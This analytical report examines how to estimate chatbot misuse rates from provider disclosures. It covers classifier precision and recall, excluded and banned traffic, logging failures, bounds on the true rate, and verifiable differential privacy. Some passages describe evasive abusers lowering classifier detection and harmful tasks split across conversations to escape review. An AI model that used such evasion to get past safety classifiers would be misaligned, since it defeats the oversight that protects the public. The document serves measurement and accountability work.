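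Published figures on misuse itself are harder to turn into a rate. OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* (2026) summarises research led by the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, in which 58.7% of custom assistants broke OpenAI's rules. Each assistant counts equally in that figure, however many people use it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, but gives no number of users or uploads to divide by. OpenAI's total is about eight times Anthropic's for the same period, but the companies differ in user numbers and detection methods, so the comparison doesn't show which service has the higher rate.

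### What providers disclose about classifier errors

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the reporting templates, which require providers to give each system's accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content. Specificity appears only in a list of optional examples. The qualitative template also calls for a measure of exposure to illegal or prohibited content, such as its share of all views.

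Precision and recall would be enough for an outsider if the provider had measured them on a random sample of its traffic. The correct flags make up a share q × precision of the traffic, and they are a share Se of all misuse, so

p = q × precision / Se.

In the example, 0.19% × 0.474 / 0.9 gives 0.10% again. Accuracy is much less useful, because a classifier that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate when the misuse rate is 0.1%.

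Social media companies have already used the new templates. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the indicators from eight platforms for the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52. By the formula above, there would be about 1.8 pieces of prohibited content for each piece it removed automatically. YouTube's recall for user content was 0.0015, which would imply about 576 pieces for each removal. However, YouTube reported ranges instead of single values, and its figure is so low that it may not measure recall in the usual sense.

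The three indicators also contain a clue about how a platform tested its classifier. If they all come from the same test set, the share of prohibited items in that set must be

(1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall/precision).

TikTok's figures give about 96%. A precision measured on such a set would be far too high for ordinary traffic, where most items are innocent. Snapchat's figures give more than 100%, so they can't all come from one test set. The template's focus on removed content may explain some of this.

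AI companies have disclosed less in their narrative reports. In its DSA report for 2024, OpenAI wrote that a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on one combined measure of precision and recall, but neither number can be worked out from a relative improvement. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* introduces the next year's report, which puts the indicators in separate data files. The letter warns that one piece of content can lead to several actions and that warnings to users count as suspensions, so an analyst can't use the number of actions as the number of flags. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that versions of Claude act as classifiers for particular policy violations, and likewise refers readers to the templates. Its data cover only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the DSA.

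Reports on ChatGPT should soon become more frequent. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026), and services in this class must report at least every six months. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026), the deadline for complying with the additional rules is four months after designation, at the end of December. To make the reports useful for estimating misuse, the Commission could ask for precision and recall on a random sample of traffic, along with the number of labels used to calculate each figure.

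### Error rates from one population applied to another

Error rates measured accurately on one set of conversations may still be wrong for the traffic in a report. Chatterji and colleagues checked the Signals classifiers against human labels on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a third-party chatbot. This protected ChatGPT users' privacy because no researcher had to read their messages. But WildChat users had agreed to share their conversations for research, which someone planning a fraud has good reason to avoid.

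The mix of innocent conversations may differ too, which can change Sp. Suppose a misuse classifier wrongly flags 4% of legitimate cybersecurity conversations and 0.02% of everything else. Sp is about 0.999 if cybersecurity makes up 2% of real traffic, but about 0.9994 in the public collection if it makes up only 1% there. An analyst who applied the public figure to the example would estimate a misuse rate of 0.14% instead of 0.10%, even though the classifier's error rate for each type of conversation is the same in both places. Sp can also vary with language, so a difference in flag rates between two countries may come from the classifier. Very large platforms are supposed to report accuracy by language in the DSA templates, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages.

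People who try to avoid detection cause a different problem by lowering Se. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 misuse conversations come from careless users, whom the classifier catches 95% of the time, and 100 come from evasive users, whom it catches 10% of the time. The overall Se is 0.865. Now suppose the users behind 400 of the careless conversations become evasive, perhaps because a trick has spread online. The number of correct flags falls from 865 to 525. An analyst who still used the old Se would report a 39% fall in misuse, even though there were still 1,000 misuse conversations.

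Evasion is probably most common among skilled and determined abusers, who may also do the most harm, so the average Se can be high even when the classifier misses most of the serious cases. More labels may not solve this, because human reviewers can also miss a harmful task split into harmless-looking pieces. The Signals classifiers receive up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, and neither a classifier nor a reviewer with only that context could connect pieces spread over several conversations.

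A provider can test its classifier by asking experts to write evasive conversations and measuring the share it flags. The provider should report this share separately from the Se for ordinary misuse. It will probably overestimate how often the classifier catches real abusers, who can keep trying new tricks until one works.

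## Misuse that never reaches the published data

A classifier can only label the conversations it receives, and a usage report may not cover all of those. Providers leave out some traffic on purpose and lose some by accident. If misuse is more common in the missing conversations than in the rest, the published rate is too low, and neither a larger sample nor less privacy noise will correct it.

### What Signals leaves out

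On the February 2026 methods page for Signals, Chatterji and colleagues list several kinds of messages that OpenAI keeps out of the sample:

- messages from accounts that were banned or deactivated
- deleted conversations
- messages from users who opted out of model training
- messages from users who give their age as under 18
- messages from enterprise customers

Some of these exclusions have good privacy reasons, and they do little harm to a study of how often people ask for recipes. They would do much more harm to a study of misuse, because providers ban accounts after finding violations, and people with something to hide have more reason than most to delete conversations or opt out of sharing them.

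Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 cases of misuse, a rate of 0.1%. The provider bans the accounts behind 700 of those cases, and the same accounts held 2,000 innocent conversations. Once it removes these 2,700 conversations from the data, 300 cases remain among 997,300 conversations, and the rate falls to 0.03%. If the provider had caught the accounts behind 900 cases, the rate would have fallen to 0.01%. Better enforcement lowers the published rate even when people attempt as much misuse as before.

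The exclusion can also create a false trend. Bans take time, so if a provider rebuilds its whole series at each release, it will have removed more misuse from the older months. Say there are 1,000 cases every month, and the provider bans the accounts behind 30% of them within a month and 80% within a year. The newest month would then show 700 cases and the month a year earlier only 200, so a reader would conclude that misuse had more than tripled.

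It isn't clear whether all five exclusions still apply. According to the October 2026 data page for version 3.0, the data cover only Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts and exclude enterprise use and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The matching methods page in *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) leaves the details to a data dictionary. Neither page mentions banned accounts, deleted conversations or training opt-outs. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI has dropped those exclusions, because the methods summary in the version 1.0 dictionary also mentioned only the age limit and the missing enterprise messages. An analyst should assume that the February list still holds until OpenAI states otherwise.

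OpenAI doesn't say on any of these pages what share of traffic each exclusion removes. Those figures would be more useful to someone studying misuse than a more exact value of σ.

### What a ban count measures

If a usage report leaves out banned accounts, the provider's ban count seems like a natural place to look for the missing misuse. Anthropic has published ban counts since at least the second half of 2024.

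| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The count for early 2026 is almost eight times the 1.45 million that Anthropic reported for the previous six months. Misuse could have grown that fast, but the number of users could also have grown, or Anthropic could have caught a wave of automated sign-ups that never sent a message.

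The grounds for a ban may have widened too. In August 2025, Anthropic described its enforcement as a response to violations of its Usage Policy. By July 2026, it also listed its consumer and commercial terms of service and its rules on supported countries. The higher success rate of appeals suggests the newer bans included more mistakes, although a different mix of people may have appealed.

To turn bans into a misuse rate, an analyst would need the number of misuse conversations in the banned accounts, the months in which they took place, and the total number of conversations in those months. Without these, she can't add the ban count to a rate from a usage report, because the ban count is a number of accounts and the rate is a share of messages. If a provider removes banned accounts from its usage data and publishes only how many it banned, outsiders can't combine the two figures into an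 overall misuse rate.

### Redactions in Anthropic's research pilot

Custom data that a provider gives researchers can also leave out misuse. In the pilot mentioned earlier, groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR wrote their own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per group. The researchers received only the resulting categories and counts. They were studying collaboration with AI, users' feelings, and the time that coding agents save, not misuse, but some categories revealed misuse anyway. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the company shared most of these categories but withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards.

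Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the amounts.

| Group | Data | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The last column covers every open-ended cluster that Anthropic redacted or removed after reading it, whether for quality, privacy or safety. It is not a misuse rate, and it excludes most clusters that described misuse because Anthropic shared them. It also excludes clusters that the system had already dropped as too small, and one entire Oxford question that Anthropic withdrew because a badly worded prompt had probably produced misleading descriptions.

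The percentages are still large compared with the misuse rates an analyst is looking for. For Stanford, 4.28% of 250,000 is about 10,700 conversations, while a misuse rate of 0.1% would mean 250. The researchers learned why Anthropic had changed or removed each cluster. A published count of conversations for each reason would show everyone else how much of the 4.28% involved safeguards.

The samples included no Team, Enterprise or API customers, and METR's came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic advises against using open-ended clusters to measure how common a harm is, because the prompts encourage Claude to name harmful behaviour, so the descriptions tend to assume the worst, and because two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends measuring rates with multiple-choice questions, which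 Claude can answer with "n/a" if a conversation contains nothing relevant.

### Records lost by accident

A provider may not know that its data are incomplete. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed two failures in its August 2026 risk report. Its biological-weapons classifiers did not run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, and flagged traffic never reached a review system. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse when it searched them.

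The best-documented accidental omission of this kind affected the Facebook data for which Evans and King built their noise correction. Alba (2021) reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* that the data covered only about half of Facebook's US users, those whose activity on political pages made their leanings clear. Facebook had told researchers that the data covered everyone.

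Researchers used the data for two years before anyone noticed the error. *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) reports that Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found it by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published separately about its most popular posts. He could do this only because the two releases covered some of the same activity.

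Even a perfect correction for the noise would only have recovered the true count for the wrong population, so no analysis of the noise could have exposed the mistake.

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in *Addendum to: Research note*, measured how the missing users had affected their own results. Restoring those users lowered the share of clicks that went to fake news from 10% to 7%. If the missing users made half of all clicks, about 4% of their clicks went to fake news. The corrected figure was still nearly three times the 2.5% found in a representative panel, because the dataset included only links with at least 100 public shares.

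The users missing from the dataset read less fake news than the others, so leaving them out made reading fake news look more common than it was. An analyst who assumes that missing chatbot traffic contains more misuse than the rest needs a reason specific to why it is missing. Account bans provide such a reason, but a logging failure may not.

### How wide the range becomes

Let m be the share of all conversations that is missing, r the misuse rate among the conversations in the data, and u the rate among the missing ones. The true rate is the weighted average

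p = (1 − m) × r + m × u.

The data contain no information about u, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two extremes gives

(1 − m)r ≤ p ≤ (1 − m)r + m.

The range is exactly as wide as m, the share of traffic that is missing. If 1% of traffic is missing and the observed rate is 0.05%, the true rate lies between 0.05% and 1.05%. The upper limit is 21 times the lower one.

| Share of traffic missing | Lower limit | Upper limit |
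|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 1.05% |
| 10% | 0.045% | 10.045% |

The sample size and ε affect only how precisely the analyst knows r, and neither appears in the formula. Suppose she has a million sampled conversations with 500 cases of misuse, Laplace noise at ε = 0.04 and, for simplicity, a classifier that makes no errors. The standard deviation of the noised count is √(500 + 1,250), or about 42, so her 95% interval for r is 0.042% to 0.058%. With 1% of traffic missing, the range for p becomes 0.041% to 1.058%. Removing all the privacy noise would narrow it to 0.045% to 1.054%. Once the missing traffic exceeds about 0.016% of the total, or one conversation in 6,000, it adds more width than sampling and noise together.

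Trends are also uncertain. If m stays at 1%, the true change between two years could differ from (1 − m) times the observed change by up to one percentage point in either direction. Misuse could therefore have fallen even if the observed rate doubled from 0.05% to 0.10%.

These limits treat r as the actual misuse rate in the data. If r is a raw flag rate, the analyst has to correct it for classifier errors first. She also needs to know m, which a reader of Signals doesn't know. For models that people run on their own computers, there is no total to divide by, so the range can describe only the traffic of a particular service.

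### What narrows the range

The upper limit assumes that every missing conversation is misuse, which is hardly ever plausible. Suppose instead that the missing traffic has at most k times the observed rate. The upper limit is then

r × (1 + m(k − 1)).

With m = 1% and r = 0.05%, the rate is 0.06% for k = 20 and 0.10% for k = 100. Even if misuse were a hundred times as common in the missing 1%, the rate would only double. But the result depends heavily on k, and the published data can't support any particular value. An analyst who uses this formula should show the result for several values of k and explain why she finds the largest one believable.

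It is better to learn something about the missing conversations themselves. A provider can often count flags in traffic it doesn't want to analyse for a usage report. The table below shows a hypothetical month in which an ordinary report would contain only the first row.

| Group | Conversations | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| In the published data | 800,000 | 400 |
| Opted out of training | 180,000 | 180 |
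| Deleted | 18,000 | unknown |
| Banned accounts | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The published rate is 0.05%. If outsiders know only that 20% of traffic is missing, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.04% to 20.04%. If the provider also publishes the counts for opted-out users and banned accounts, there are 1,580 known cases of misuse, and only the deleted conversations remain uncertain. This narrows the range to between 0.16% and 1.96%. The lower end is now about three times the published rate, so the extra counts also show that the published rate was far too low.

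Under conversation-level privacy, these counts use little of the privacy budget because the groups don't overlap. At ε = 0.04, the noise in the sum of three counts has a standard deviation of 61 conversations, or 0.006% of the month's traffic.

Deleted conversations are harder to account for, because nobody can classify them after deletion. The provider could run its classifier when each message arrives and keep a running total of the results even after conversations are deleted. If at most 1% of the deleted conversations were misuse by that count, they would add at most 180 cases, and the upper limit in the example would fall to 0.18%.

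If the missing records still exist, reviewers can read a random sample of them. If they find no misuse in 3,000 conversations, the misuse rate among the missing conversations is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. With 1% of traffic missing, this narrows the original range from 0.05%–1.05% to 0.0495%–0.0505%. Anthropic could search its contractor traffic only because it had kept the raw transcripts.

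Outside data could in principle provide another check, as they did for Facebook. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, a public platform that analyses real chatbot conversations. Its co-lead, Anka Reuel of Stanford, says that no independent source can corroborate the companies' own reports. A public collection might well reveal a large error in the reported share of coding or writing. It is less likely to reveal one in the reported share of misuse because, as with WildChat, the participants agreed to share their chats.

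### Checking that the noise is honest

So far the provider's reports have been incomplete but truthful, but it could also cheat. Suppose it has 1,279 flags, announces noise with a standard deviation of 35, and publishes 1,209. That figure is two standard deviations below the true count, which chance alone could explain, and the provider can't reveal the noise without giving up the privacy protection.

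Outsiders can test the size of the noise if the provider publishes the same count twice with separate noise draws. The difference between the two versions has variance 2σ², so outsiders could estimate σ to within about 10% (one standard error) from 50 pairs. Publishing each count twice uses additional privacy budget, and the test can't detect a provider that subtracts 70 flags from both versions, because the subtraction cancels out.

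Verifiable differential privacy closes that loophole with cryptography. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) describes a protocol that lets a provider prove, while keeping the noise secret, that it added fresh random noise to a count. The protocol relies on commitments. A commitment hides a number, but whoever made it can't change the number later. Anyone can also combine commitments to several numbers into a commitment to their sum.

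For a single provider, the protocol runs as follows:

1. There is a public commitment to each person's input, which is 1 or 0 depending on whether the record counts.
2. The provider chooses a long list of secret bits, commits to each one, and proves that each is either 0 or 1.
3. The provider and the verifier together generate a public list of fair coin flips. Each side commits to a random number before seeing the other's, so neither can steer the result.
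4. Wherever the public coin is 1, the provider flips its secret bit. The new bits are fair even if the provider chose the original ones dishonestly, and only the provider knows them.
5. The provider adds the new bits to the true count and publishes the total, along with a number that opens the combined commitment.
6. The verifier combines all the commitments, adjusts for the public coins, and checks that the result matches the published total.

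If the provider used different bits, changed an input or made up the total, the check fails, unless the provider can break the underlying cryptography.

The noise is the sum of N fair bits, so it follows a binomial distribution with mean N/2 and variance N/4. Biswas and Cormode use the condition

ε = 10 × √(ln(2/δ)/N).

At ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000, this requires 1,221 bits. The analyst subtracts 610.5 from the published total, and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 17.5, compared with 3.7 for ordinary Gaussian noise at the same ε and δ. Corrected scores still work. For example, the corrected version of e^(βX) is e^(βW)/cosh(β/2)^N, where W is the total after the subtraction.

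Later work covers other kinds of noise. In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025), the prover and verifier jointly generate committed noise from a chosen distribution, which could in principle be the Gaussian that OpenAI uses. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) covers systems where each user's device randomises its own answer. The device and the server both contribute randomness, and the device proves that it did the computation correctly.

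### Why a valid proof doesn't show that the log is complete

A proof of this kind shows only that the published total was computed correctly from the committed inputs, so it can't reveal that a conversation was never committed. Biswas and Cormode note that with a single trusted provider, the provider decides which inputs to include. If it leaves out all banned accounts and then follows the protocol, the proof is valid, but the published total omits any misuse by those accounts.

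Their protocol can guarantee that every honest participant's input counts, provided participants publish the commitments themselves. This suits a survey or a vote, but not estimating misuse, because the people whose records matter most would have to report themselves. A fraudster could commit to 0, which is a valid input, or not take part.

Munilla Garrido, Babel and Sedlmeir (2022), in *Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling*, prevent false answers by linking the proof to a digitally signed ID card. A person asked for her age can't lie, because the government has signed her date of birth. For a chatbot conversation, normally only the provider can sign the label "misuse", and the provider's honesty is in question.

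Audits can go further, but they establish only what the auditors test. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the pilot's published clusters, and the team failed. That result is good evidence about privacy, but the team didn't test whether the clusters included all the conversations they should have. Auditors can also inspect code, as Google's Recorder release allows, to learn how a system processes the records it receives, but they can't learn from the code which records never arrived.

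To check whether the log is complete, an auditor would compare it with an independent count of traffic, such as billing records or the number of requests the servers handled. If the servers handled 1,000,000 conversations and the log contains 990,000, then m is 1%, and the formula above gives the range. The auditor would need access to the company's systems and some assurance that the same fault doesn't affect both counts.

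She could also send test conversations through ordinary accounts and ask to see them in the log. If she sends 300 and finds them all, she can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of conversations go missing. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 tests. Outsiders can't do this alone by looking for their tests in published statistics, because at the traffic assumed earlier for Signals, a single message has about a one in 780,000 chance of entering the monthly sample.

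The tests also have to cover every route people use to reach the model, and some should come from accounts that the provider later bans or conversations that the tester deletes. The gap in Anthropic's contractor traffic came from an internal setting that turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so an auditor who tested only ordinary customer accounts would have missed it.
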